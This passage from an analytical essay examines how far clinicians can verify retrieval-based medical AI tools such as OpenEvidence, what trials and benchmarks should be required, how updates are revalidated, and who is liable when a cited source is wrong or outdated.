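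The trial shows that physicians with AI training and other references at hand can still follow bad AI advice. Every participant had that training, so the trial doesn't support Ashoo's conclusion that it made no difference. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

Experience seems to help more. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The study used images and a simulated AI, so the figures don't carry over directly to cited text. The pattern is still worrying for OpenEvidence, because early-career doctors are among its main users, according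 to the iamedicale post *OpenEvidence*.

In a randomized trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve them (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). The result may not hold for physicians, but it is a reason not to assume that more explanation always makes a tool safer.

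Automation bias also affects real patients, and it predates language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly interpreted as atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### When physicians do look at the sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, come closest to testing the safeguard that the US exemption relies on. They built CORA, a retrieval-based tool for skin diseases, and tested it with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

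Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their view of the sources strongly predicted when they changed their minds:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
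| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Checking worked well when the physicians judged that the sources didn't support a wrong answer. When a source seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, which is roughly what Di Bello and Angioni feared.

Those 23 cases are a small sample, but the gap between 34.8% and 92.0% is too large to be easily explained by chance. Its cause is less clear. Physicians may have judged the sources generously because they already found CORA's answer convincing, not been persuaded by the citations. CORA always showed sources, so the study has no uncited errors to compare with the cited ones.

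The study may also overestimate how well checking works in a clinic. The physicians had to assess the sources and had already committed to an answer, whereas a clinician who asks a tool because they don't know the answer has no view to defend. The questions were also about the participants' own specialty, unlike many that physicians ask OpenEvidence.

Reading a source doesn't help much if the reader can't judge it. Yesil Science's *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (2026) reports a trial in which acute-care physicians were willing to act on fabricated abstracts because they were well written. With OpenEvidence, the more realistic danger is that the tool will misinterpret a genuine paper. Lotan, Omar and colleagues examined 4,979 of its citations in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties* (2026) and confirmed none as fabricated. However, UW School of Pharmacy's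 *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that University of Wisconsin researchers found examples of misread research in the tool's answers about drugs, as well as a dangerously high dose.

### How often clinicians open the sources

No published study appears to have measured how often clinicians open the citations in a retrieval-based tool during patient care. The physicians who tested CORA had to rate its sources, so that study doesn't show how often clinicians would check them in practice. Developers could probably measure this from their own records. Harvard Medical School reports that researchers used a language model to sort OpenEvidence queries by purpose and topic, and counting clicks on citations should be easier.

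The only evidence so far comes from interviews. Most doctors NBC News asked said they click on OpenEvidence's sources only when they get an unexpected result, according to Gizmodo. NBC spoke with more than two dozen people for the story, and beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool* shows that these included administrators, students and researchers as well as doctors. The sample of doctors is therefore very small, and they may not report their own habits accurately.

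If the interviews are typical, the way clinicians check answers leaves a serious gap. Checking surprising answers is sensible and would probably catch a wildly wrong dose of a familiar drug, but it would miss an error that matches what the clinician already believes. A doctor who learned the 2009 equation in medical school would find nothing odd about an eGFR of 31.2. Surprises may also be rare, since *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early studies, found that the tool often reinforced clinicians' decisions without changing them. The review also found errors of interpretation despite accurate citations.

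### How long checking takes

If an answer has eight citations and each takes three minutes to open, read and compare with the answer, checking them all takes 24 minutes. Precision AQ's *What Physicians See When They Search Your Drug* puts the average primary care consultation at under eight minutes. This marketing blog is a weak source, but even in a consultation three times as long, checking the citations would leave no time for the patient.

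In a clinical trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians diagnose written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model took an average of 519 seconds per case, and the others took 565, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The 46-second difference was not statistically significant. Even if the model did save that time, a 24-minute check would take about 31 times as long as the time saved.

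Eight citations per answer may also be an underestimate. Lotan and colleagues examined 4,979 citations from answers to 150 prompts, or about 33 per answer. Checking 33 citations at three minutes each would take about 100 minutes. The average OpenEvidence user asks about 43 questions a month, so checking even eight citations per answer would take about 17 hours a month.

Ashoo rightly concludes that if physicians must read the studies, weigh the evidence and reach their own conclusion, there may be little reason to use AI at all. But a clinician can often get most of the protection of complete verification from a much smaller check. Opening only the source that decides each question, for all 43 questions, would take just over two hours a month. Doing this only for the one answer in four that could cause serious harm would take about half an hour. However, it is difficult to know which source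 decides a question and which answers could cause serious harm.

### The case for using answers without checking everything

Clinicians already follow guidelines without reading the trials behind them and act on colleagues' advice without tracing its sources. In a randomized study of internal medicine faculty, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice* (2026), physicians adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they thought the advice came from AI or a human specialist. On this evidence, they don't defer to AI more than to people. It would be hard to justify requiring clinicians to fully check the sources only when advice comes from software, unless the software is less reliable or its errors are harder to see.

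But a specialist can ask about the patient and usually knows when a case is outside their field. Specialists also don't all make the same mistake at once, whereas one outdated passage can mislead every user of a tool.

Clinicians also seem wary of AI. In epocrates' *Survey* (2026), a company survey of 519 clinicians, 82% named lack of trust as a problem with AI, as did 89% of those who used it. Many use it cautiously, to recall evidence or test an idea. However, a general distrust of AI isn't enough to identify which answer is wrong.

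Evidence from real care is also more reassuring than the laboratory experiments. The trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. The researchers found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, and took this as evidence that physicians hadn't simply adopted the chatbot's content. The trial could have missed small effects, though, and the chatbot wasn't a tool for looking up cited evidence.

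The best reason not to require clinicians to check every source is that patients may do worse if clinicians stop using the tools. Physicians were wrong in 29% of decisions without CORA and 17% with it. When they used it, they corrected almost five errors for every right answer they abandoned. If they had to check every source, busy clinicians might rely on memory instead, which would bring back many of those errors. However, these figures give all errors equal weight, and a tool that prevented five minor mistakes but caused one death would not be an improvement.

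### Designs that make checking realistic

Developers can do more to shorten the check than clinicians can by trying harder. These changes would help with different parts of the metformin question:

| Change to the display | What the clinician would see | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The exact passage with the text around it | The 2009 formula and the warning that it is for reference only | Documents that the search never returned |
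| The date and status of each source | A note that US laboratories now use a newer equation | A source that nobody has marked as outdated |
| The calculation | The equation, the man's details and the result of 31.2 | Whether this is the right equation |
| A notice of conflicts | Both estimates, 31.2 and 28.7, on either side of the cut-off | Conflicts with documents outside the corpus |
| The deciding source first | A link to the equation ahead of the seven others | A wrong choice of deciding source |
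| Missing facts | A question about whether he already takes metformin | Gaps that the software doesn't recognize |

The notice of conflicts is probably the most valuable of these, because it reveals an omission that a clinician could not find even by reading the displayed source carefully. It is also fairly hard to provide, since the search must find both equations and the model must detect that they disagree. Showing the calculation is easier, but it would help only clinicians who know about the change.

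A short quotation saves the clinician from searching through a long page, but it can leave out context. Quoting only the 2009 formula, for example, would omit the warning at the top of the page.

Source ratings such as OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade have a similar weakness. They could help a clinician choose which paper to open, but if the tool has misread a high-quality trial, the high grade may make the wrong answer more convincing.

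No published trial appears to have compared clinicians' decisions with and without these features. The results with CORA suggest that a feature makes clinicians safer only if they reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. If they only find answers easier to verify, the feature could be increasing their trust in right and wrong answers alike. General warnings to check the sources seem unlikely to improve safety, since the physicians in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of training and still followed planted errors. A specific warning, such as "two equations disagree about this patient", gives the clinician something to act on.

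### What a clinician can fairly be asked to do

A duty to check every citation would be unrealistic, and it would not protect anyone if every clinician broke it. Di Bello and Angioni recommend treating an answer as usable only after it passes eight checks, including whether the source is current, whether it concerns the right drug and patients, and whether any restrictions are missing. This is reasonable for an unfamiliar chemotherapy dose but excessive for a routine question about a drug that the clinician prescribes every day.

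A fairer duty would depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do, whether the clinician could reverse the decision, and how well they know the subject. The clinician should give the tool the relevant facts about the patient and, when the stakes are high, open the source the answer mainly relies on. If the subject is unfamiliar, asking a pharmacist or specialist may be better than reading eight papers. If the clinician has no time to check a recommendation that could be dangerous, they shouldn't rely on the tool alone.

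In the metformin case, this means noticing that 31.2 is very close to the cut-off of 30 and asking where the number came from. That is a reasonable use of three minutes, and the small margin is a reason to check even if the clinician has never heard of the 2021 equation. It would be unreasonable to expect the clinician to discover unaided that the corpus lacks that equation, because that would require a separate literature search, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

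If the US exemption depends on clinicians catching omissions and convincing misreadings, it therefore places too great a burden on them. They are much better able to notice that an answer doesn't fit the patient or that a result is borderline, if the tool gives them the necessary information. If it doesn't show which equation it used, clinicians can't do the three-minute check, and it would be unfair to blame them for that, whatever a court might decide.

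## What evidence should be required, and what researchers should provide

A clinician can check one answer in three minutes but cannot tell how often a tool is wrong, or whether patients do better when their doctors use it. Only research can establish these things, and people disagree about how much should be done before a tool is widely used.

Some would accept good results on test questions followed by monitoring, which is roughly the approach in the FDA's competency proposal. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) suggest that automated safety tests could become a standard part of regulatory clearance and continue as surveillance afterwards. They also question what critics are comparing AI with, since doing nothing for the patient risked severe harm 37% of the time in their test cases, more often than any AI system they tested.

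Others want prospective trials, in which researchers decide in advance what to measure and then follow clinicians or patients. A study in Science in April 2026 found that a language model made a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at initial triage in 67.1% of 76 emergency cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians. The researchers still called for prospective trials of safety and real-world impact, epocrates reported. Kim and colleagues also warn that better answers from a tool do not necessarily lead to better decisions by clinicians.

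OpenEvidence is already widely used, so it is too late to demand a trial first. Researchers can still run trials while it is in use, and developers can hold back new functions, such as placing drug orders, until there is evidence for them.

### What each kind of study can show

| Study | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Ask the tool fixed questions and grade the answers | How often answers are wrong, and on which subjects | What clinicians do with the answers |
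| Retrieval test | Grade the passages that the search returns | Whether an error began in the search or in the model | Whether the error matters to patients |
| Simulated cases | Have clinicians work through written cases with and without the tool | Whether the tool changes decisions, including when it is wrong | Behavior under real time pressure |
| Trial in care | Randomly give some clinicians or patients the tool | Whether the tool changes care or health | Rare harms and later versions |
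| Monitoring | Track errors and outcomes after release | Rare errors, declining performance and unexpected uses | Whether the tool caused a change, if there is no comparison group |

In the metformin case, a question set would show that the tool gives an eGFR of 31.2, and a retrieval test would trace that figure to the 2009 equation. Simulated cases would show how many clinicians then keep the man on the drug. Only a trial or monitoring could show whether real patients are harmed.

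Question sets have improved a great deal. Wu and colleagues built the NOHARM benchmark from 100 real requests for advice that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, changing details to protect patients. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient, so the benchmark penalizes a tool for leaving out an important test as well as for recommending a dangerous drug. The systems tested made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Four retrieval-based clinical tools had the lowest rates.

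These percentages are not rates of actual harm, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it, and a physician might have taken that action anyway. The benchmark did not check citations.

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* describes a way to isolate the effect of retrieval, which comparisons of different products can't do. Its researchers asked the same models questions about a German guideline on oral cancer, with and without giving them access to it. They used a search system that anyone can inspect and scored the search separately from the answers.

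### What the field has measured

Research on medical retrieval has focused on whether answers are accurate. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 70 studies, of which 69 assessed accuracy. Only two addressed privacy, and three tested for intentional or unintentional harm, although the review reports that last count out of 37 studies instead of 70. The reviewers, who work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, found no standard way to evaluate these systems.

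A larger and more recent review is by Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*. It covers 157 studies from January 2024 to May 2026:

| What the study included | Studies out of 157 |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by people, often clinicians | 94 (60%) |
| A separate test of retrieval | 47 (30%) |
| A formal assessment of safety | 45 (29%) |
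| A pilot in a realistic workflow, or a study with intended users | 17 (11%) |
| A check that cited sources were correct | 12 (8%) |
| A test of how the system handles conflicting evidence | 9 (6%) |
| Use in routine care, or monitoring after release | 3 (2%) |
| A prospective clinical study | 2 (1%) |

The categories overlap. The review does not report how many studies measured patients' health, but 140 of the 157 were tested only offline, so at most 17 could have measured it.

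Only nine studies examined conflicting evidence, which is a particular weakness because a tool can do well on ordinary questions and still mishandle two kidney equations that disagree. Only 26 of the 94 human evaluations reported how well the raters agreed with each other. Without that figure, a difference between two tools may only reflect a difference between raters.

### Trials with clinicians

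The closest thing to a randomized trial of a retrieval-based tool in real care is Ke, Yang Ong and colleagues' (2025) test of PEACH, a chatbot that draws on Singapore General Hospital's own protocols for patients about to have surgery. They compared resident physicians' assessments with and without PEACH. It did not significantly reduce documentation time overall. It saved 5.77 minutes for patients of moderate complexity, but that was a subgroup result. The trial provides little evidence about general search tools, because the hospital's protocols are a much smaller collection than the medical literature.

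The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* identifies further weaknesses. The trial covered 272 patient encounters but only 14 physicians. In 26 encounters, physicians were supposed to have PEACH but didn't use it, and the analysis counted these encounters in the group without it. This undermines the randomization, since physicians may have skipped the tool for a particular kind of patient. The trial also did not measure how patients fared after surgery.

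A more direct test of a commercial product has finished, but its results do not appear to have been published. Internal medicine physicians were to use either OpenEvidence or ChatGPT to solve cases based on real patients in a 90-minute session, and graders would not know which tool each physician had used (Veeva's *Physician response evaluation with contextual insights vs standard engines*). The plan was for 56 participants, but Tundra Space's entry, *Comparing OpenEvidence and GPT-4 for Diagnostic Reasoning and Management Decisions*, lists an enrollment of 41 and a completion date of December 30, 2025. The trial should help a hospital choose between the two products, but it can't show that either one improves decisions because it has no group working without AI.

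Another study shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In *Impact of a mobile reference application on the efficiency and accuracy*, 37 physicians, nurses and technicians in Italy and France looked up technical facts about implanted heart devices. They answered 56.8% of questions correctly with conventional methods, 80.4% with AI-assisted search and 95.9% with a specialized app. AI search looks like a large improvement over conventional methods, but the app was much more accurate than AI search and about as fast. For metformin, the right comparison might be an ordinary kidney-dosing calculator.

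Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six simulated cases. Physicians did better when they used GPT-5.4, or could use any resource, including AI, than when they used conventional resources. However, they often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 gave them. The study didn't assign anyone to a retrieval-based tool, so it can't show how much such tools help.

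### Whether patients do better

No published randomized trial appears to have shown whether a retrieval-based tool for clinicians improves patients' health. Some trials have given retrieval-based tools to patients, but measured other outcomes. In *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent*, 86 patients learned about their CT scan from a chatbot or a doctor. The two groups found the information about equally clear, and consultations were shorter after the chatbot, but doctors were better at easing concerns. In *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, a four-week pilot with 45 dialysis patients, the main outcome was how much information patients still needed.

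The best evidence on health comes from a trial of a language model with no described retrieval step. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. For half of them, the record system included a GPT-4o assistant instructed to follow national guidelines. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks.

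The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering an event such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the assistant's favor (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible with a moderate benefit or none. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the assistant but the adjusted odds were lower, which is another reason not to conclude that the assistant reduced treatment failure.

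Experts rated diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly in the group with the assistant. However, they were judging written records, and officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into them. Better notes are therefore weaker evidence of better care than they appear.

The trial also suggests that good advice may fail to help patients because officers often don't follow it. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed only 19.5% of them, and the experts thought the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. A benchmark would have measured the quality of the warnings but not how officers responded to them.

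Trials have a serious limitation of their own, which is size. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate of bad outcomes without the tool and p₂ is the rate with it. The Kenyan trial was designed to detect a halving of the rate from 2% to 1%, which requires about 2,300 patients per group. The researchers increased this by half, to about 3,500, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.8% would require about 110,000 per group, including the same increase. Agweyu and colleagues similarly report that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as deaths, could take more than 100,000 patients.

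A trial of 220,000 patients is too large for most research teams but not for the largest products. At the Kenyan trial's pace of about 94 patients per clinician, it would require about 2,300 clinicians for 12 weeks. Health systems that plan to connect OpenEvidence to their records could switch it on at randomly chosen clinics first, then use existing records to compare hospital admissions and prescribing errors between clinics with and without it. This would be cheaper than telephoning every patient, as the Kenyan researchers did, but would miss harms that are not recorded.

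### How much evidence is enough

Supporters of benchmarks are right that trials are slow. The Kenyan trial used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o and appeared in June 2026, when much stronger models were available. Supporters of trials are right that a benchmark can't show what clinicians do with an answer. The disagreement is easier to settle for particular functions than for AI in general:

- **Quoting guidelines and drug labels.** A question set, a retrieval test and monitoring are probably enough.
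- **Recommending treatment for a patient.** The developer should also test the tool with clinicians on simulated cases, some with planted errors. CORA, the skin-disease tool, shows that such a study is feasible with 46 physicians. A trial in care should follow if the tool is widely used.
- **Acting without a clinician's approval.** A prospective trial should come before general release.

Monitoring can't make up for missing evidence unless someone records what happened. The review of surgical AI describes a tool that helped decide, in 6,193 cases, whether surgical patients also needed a medical team. Physicians gave feedback on only 17% of those cases, so the tool's reported accuracy is based on that minority. The reported accuracy could be too high or too low if physicians mostly responded when something looked wrong or when they had time.

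### Why validation expires

A test result applies to the model, corpus and search system as they were on the test date. OpenEvidence released three new models in September 2026, so the two product comparisons from June can't show how it performs with them. Publication also adds delay. The Nature Medicine comparison appeared more than six months after submission, according to JMIR.

A better model doesn't guarantee a better product. In further tests by Kim and colleagues, even an improved search did not help the two best models, and a conventional search lowered GPT-5.4's score by 5.0 percentage points on a set of difficult published cases. If a developer upgrades the model but keeps an old search system, the search could therefore start to do more harm than good.

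Prompt wording also affects performance. In NOHARM, a prompt asking for complete recommendations helped the general models but made the clinical tools worse, perhaps because it interfered with instructions the tools' developers had already tuned.

Zhao, Miao and colleagues recommend version tracking, repeated checks of retrieval and citations, thresholds for action, and a way to return to an earlier version. They don't say how much to retest after each kind of change. A reasonable rule would be:

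| What changed | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | Questions on the affected subject, and whether the search finds the new document |
| Search or ranking | Retrieval across all subjects, then the full question set |
| Language model | The full question set with and without retrieval, and citation support |
| Instructions or display | Omissions and citations, plus a short test with clinicians |
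| Intended use or users | Everything, including simulated cases |
| Medical practice, but not the product | Questions on that subject, as soon as the new advice appears |

Suppose a tool still uses the 2009 kidney equation when the professional societies recommend the 2021 one. The developer could update it as follows:

1. Find every passage that contains or relies on the old equation, and remove it or label it as superseded.
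2. Ask questions whose answers should change. For the man in the example, the estimate should fall from 31.2 to 28.7.
3. Ask questions whose answers should stay the same. If his creatinine were 1.2, the equations would give 75.7 and 69.2, both far above the limits for metformin. At 4.0 they would give 17.7 and 16.3, both far below.
4. Repeat each question several times, with and without his race.
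5. Ask a sample of unrelated drug questions, in case the update has disturbed the search.
6. Release the update if it passes, and keep the old version in case it must be restored.

This could take a day or two, without repeating a clinical trial. Changing the language model is a bigger change because it can alter every answer and how persuasive the answers are. If the full question set shows a substantial shift, the developer should repeat the study with clinicians.

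### What researchers should disclose

Researchers should report the product, its model, the test date, and the corpus and its version. For systems they build themselves, they should also report how they split documents into passages and ranked the passages. Zhao, Miao and colleagues want these details treated as essential, because two systems with the same description can behave differently. OpenEvidence has no public version numbers, so anyone testing it should save every question and answer with the date.

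They should also keep the test questions and answer key out of the corpus. Guidelines belong there because the tool is supposed to find them, but if it can also find a paper that lists the test questions with their answers, a high score may show only that it looked up the answers. Wu and colleagues released 30% of their cases and kept 70% private. To see how leaked answers would affect scores, they gave one model the answers to the public cases and trained another on them. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the main comparison showed this pattern.

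Researchers should report disappointing results as prominently as good ones. The Singapore hospital's news article, SGH, says that PEACH cut documentation time by nearly six minutes per patient, but that figure matches the subgroup result, not the trial's overall finding. A hospital that read only the news article might buy the tool for a saving that most of its staff would not get. Researchers should also report refusals to answer, withdrawn participants and dangerous errors, even if the average result is excellent.

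Reporting guidelines help readers find such information and judge a study's quality, though a well-reported study can still be poor. TRIPOD-LLM covers biomedical research on language models, and CONSORT-AI, which the Kenyan trial followed, covers randomized trials of AI. Reporting is still uneven. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* found that, among 19 trials, the median trial reported nine of the items that reviewers looked for and the most complete reported 14.

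Researchers should disclose funding and other interests because vendors' studies tend to favor their own products. In Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), physicians who expressed a preference favored the company's own DoxGPT at more than twice the rate of the alternatives, across 1,315 comparisons. Doximity also reported that in 67% of comparisons the preferred answer was nearly the same or only a bit better. OpenEvidence came first in the study by Feng and colleagues, which it helped to run. Both results could be true, since the second study didn't include DoxGPT, but buyers should be wary when each company's product comes first in a study the company helped to organize.

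Academic researchers can have competing interests too. Some of the NOHARM researchers have consulted for Google or Google DeepMind, whose models they tested. They disclosed this and released part of their data, so others can check for bias.

Companies also choose which findings to promote. In a press release, OpenEvidence said that the NOHARM benchmark results "should be taken with a grain of salt" but celebrated the same project's finding that physicians given a free choice used OpenEvidence more than all other external chatbots combined. That finding shows that the product is popular, but not that its answers are right.

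### Whether outsiders can test closed products

Outsiders can test a closed product by hand, within limits. The review *OpenEvidence* reports that full access to the product requires proof of being a health professional or student, though a public version also exists. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries searched for 10 common conditions and produced 80 evaluations. A sample that size can reveal obvious weaknesses but is far too small to measure rare errors. Users can't see the full corpus or which passages the search discarded, so they often can't tell why an answer was wrong.

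Larger tests need a programming interface that lets software submit thousands of questions, and the developer decides who gets access. Wu and colleagues asked several companies for access and tested four clinical tools. Where they also tested a product by hand, it scored lower than it did through the interface. They ran the two tests at different times, so updates may explain the gap, but the interface may also not behave exactly like the product clinicians use. A fair test should include a sample of questions put to the ordinary product.

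Developers have some good reasons to limit access. A rival could use thousands of answers to copy the product, and OpenEvidence says it refused the Nature Medicine team for a similar reason. Unlimited testing costs money, and licenses for journal articles may restrict automated use. Results can also be out of date or reflect a temporary problem with the product. One company in the NOHARM study said it was updating its system at the time and asked for a repeat, and the researchers published both results.

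None of these reasons justifies refusing all independent tests of a product that hundreds of thousands of clinicians use. An independent laboratory could agree not to build a competing product, and the developer could agree not to store the test questions. The developer could see the results before publication, correct factual mistakes and request a second test, but it should not be able to block publication. Hospitals could require developers to allow independent testing before connecting a tool to their records.

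## Who is liable when a source is wrong, outdated or sponsored?

Even a well-tested tool will give some wrong answers, and patients harmed by them may seek compensation. No court appears to have ruled on who must pay when a retrieval-based clinical tool relies on a bad source, so lawyers must reason from malpractice law and older cases about textbooks, newspapers and pilots' charts. In the European Union, a new law that treats software as a product takes effect on December 9, 2026, and should make some claims against developers easier.

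### Four faults and who could have prevented them

| Fault | Example | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The source was wrong from the start | A drug reference prints a dose in grams that should be in milligrams | The author and the publisher |
| The source was right but is now superseded or retracted | The tool uses the 2009 kidney equation for the man on metformin | The developer, once someone has announced the change |
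| The tool misreported a sound source | The label says "not recommended" and the answer says "contraindicated" | The developer and the model supplier |
| The tool preferred weaker evidence | It ranks a manufacturer's leaflet above an independent guideline | The developer |

In the metformin case, NIDDK had marked the 2009 equation as old. The hospital and the clinician each had a chance to catch the error. The developer could have fixed it most easily, by removing or labeling the passage for every user at once, but that alone does not make the developer liable.

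Retraction is more serious than replacement. A superseded equation was reasonable when it appeared, whereas a journal usually retracts a paper because nobody should rely on its findings. The retraction notice is often a separate document, so a copy that entered the corpus earlier may not include it. A tool can also cite a review that relied on the retracted paper and has no notice of its own, so even a clinician who opens the cited source will see no sign of the retraction.

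### Why following a tool and ignoring it can both be risky

A malpractice claim is normally a negligence claim, in which the patient must show that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused an injury. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, the surgical society SAGES defines the standard as the skill and care of a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty and similar circumstances. It asks whether surgeons are negligent when they follow flawed AI advice or when they ignore better advice.

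Suppose that a competent physician would have used the 2021 equation and stopped the man's metformin. The clinician's legal position then depends on the combination of advice and response:

| The tool's advice | The clinician's response | Likely position if the man develops lactic acidosis |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the drug (wrong) | Continues it | At risk, because a competent colleague would have stopped it |
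| Continue the drug (wrong) | Stops it | Little risk |
| Stop the drug (right) | Stops it | Little risk |
| Stop the drug (right) | Continues it | At risk, and the tool's records show that the clinician had a warning |

The tool's advice does not set the standard of care in any of these cases, but it can be used as evidence. A clinician could defend following a wrong answer by arguing that competent colleagues rely on the same product, and would have to explain ignoring a correct one.

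The standard of care can also change as medical practice does. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that medical AI is not yet customary, so failing to use it is not yet negligent. That is becoming less certain for retrieval-based tools as more physicians use them. But widespread use doesn't prove that careful practice requires these tools, because physicians can find the same guidelines in other ways.

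AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes an older legal analysis of eight scenarios, which concluded that physicians would be liable only if they departed from the standard of care and an injury resulted. The "safest" use of AI was therefore to confirm decisions that a physician would have made anyway. This is poor clinical advice if followed strictly, because physicians could not use the tool to correct their decisions. It may not be legally safe either, because a tool that relies on outdated sources would confirm outdated practices.

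The patient also has to prove causation, which may be harder than showing that the equation was old. If a cystatin C test would have put his eGFR at 33, a careful physician might also have continued the drug. Lactic acidosis can have other causes, such as a severe infection. The patient needs evidence that a correct answer would have changed his treatment and that the change would have prevented his illness.

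US medical boards already expect clinicians to write down their reasons, and *Augmentation or erosion?* also recommends it. These written reasons are also useful in court. A note such as "eGFR near the cut-off, cystatin C ordered" would help a careful clinician and show a court what a careless one failed to consider.

### When the hospital is liable

Hospitals can be liable in two ways. An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so a patient may be able to sue the hospital over an employed doctor's mistake even if the hospital knew nothing about the tool. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if it connects a tool without reasonable checks or ignores reports that the tool uses an old equation. If the outdated passage came from the hospital's own protocol, it would be hard to blame the developer for the content.

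Local testing can therefore create legal risk as well as reduce it. A hospital that finds an error and does nothing is in a worse position than one that had no reason to know about it. But deliberate ignorance is a bad defense for a hospital that knows hundreds of its doctors use the product. Testing the product and acting promptly on the results would be good evidence of reasonable care.

### The cases so far

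The review *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* found no established malpractice liability for harm from health information that language models generate. The law is unsettled, so someone could still be held liable. Three developments illustrate some of the arguments likely to come.

The most prominent US suit is *Winters v. OpenAI*, in which a pastor, Scott Winters, alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him. His lawyer says a physician who gave the same advice would be guilty of malpractice, while OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a doctor and should not replace medical care (MDLinx, *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him*, 2026). The suit combines product liability with claims under new California laws on AI in health care, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*. The law firm warns that the suit's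 legal theories could also expose health care providers that deploy AI to liability. The court has grouped the suit with other ChatGPT cases in San Francisco. A ruling that a chatbot is a product would help patients who sue the developers of clinical tools, but those developers could still argue that a professional stood between their software and the patient.

That argument has already had some success with older software. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, by Hogan Lovells, describes *Sampson v. HeartWise*, which involved a program for preventing heart disease. The court relied on a license that left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans. The firm suggests developers may also reduce their risk by describing AI in marketing and training as an aid to medical judgment. This description is more convincing if the product gives clinicians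 a realistic chance to exercise that judgment.

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol for this. Sokol also reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, has received referrals about misuse of AI. These claims and referrals are only allegations, and none is reported to involve a retrieval-based tool.

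### Why publishers have usually escaped

If the source itself was wrong, the patient might think of suing its publisher. Courts have mostly rejected such claims.

In *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott Co.* (1988), a nursing student sued the publisher of a nursing textbook after she consulted it, treated her constipation with a hydrogen peroxide enema and was injured. The publisher's editors had suggested structural changes and read the text for clarity, but nobody at the company had written that section or checked the treatment. The federal district court in Maryland held that a publisher that only publishes an outside author's work has no duty of care for its content. The court did not decide whether the author was liable, which it said would depend on the kind of publication, its audience, causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

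The student had also claimed strict liability, under which the seller of a defective product pays for the harm even if it took all possible care. The court refused to apply this rule to ideas in a book, partly to protect free speech.

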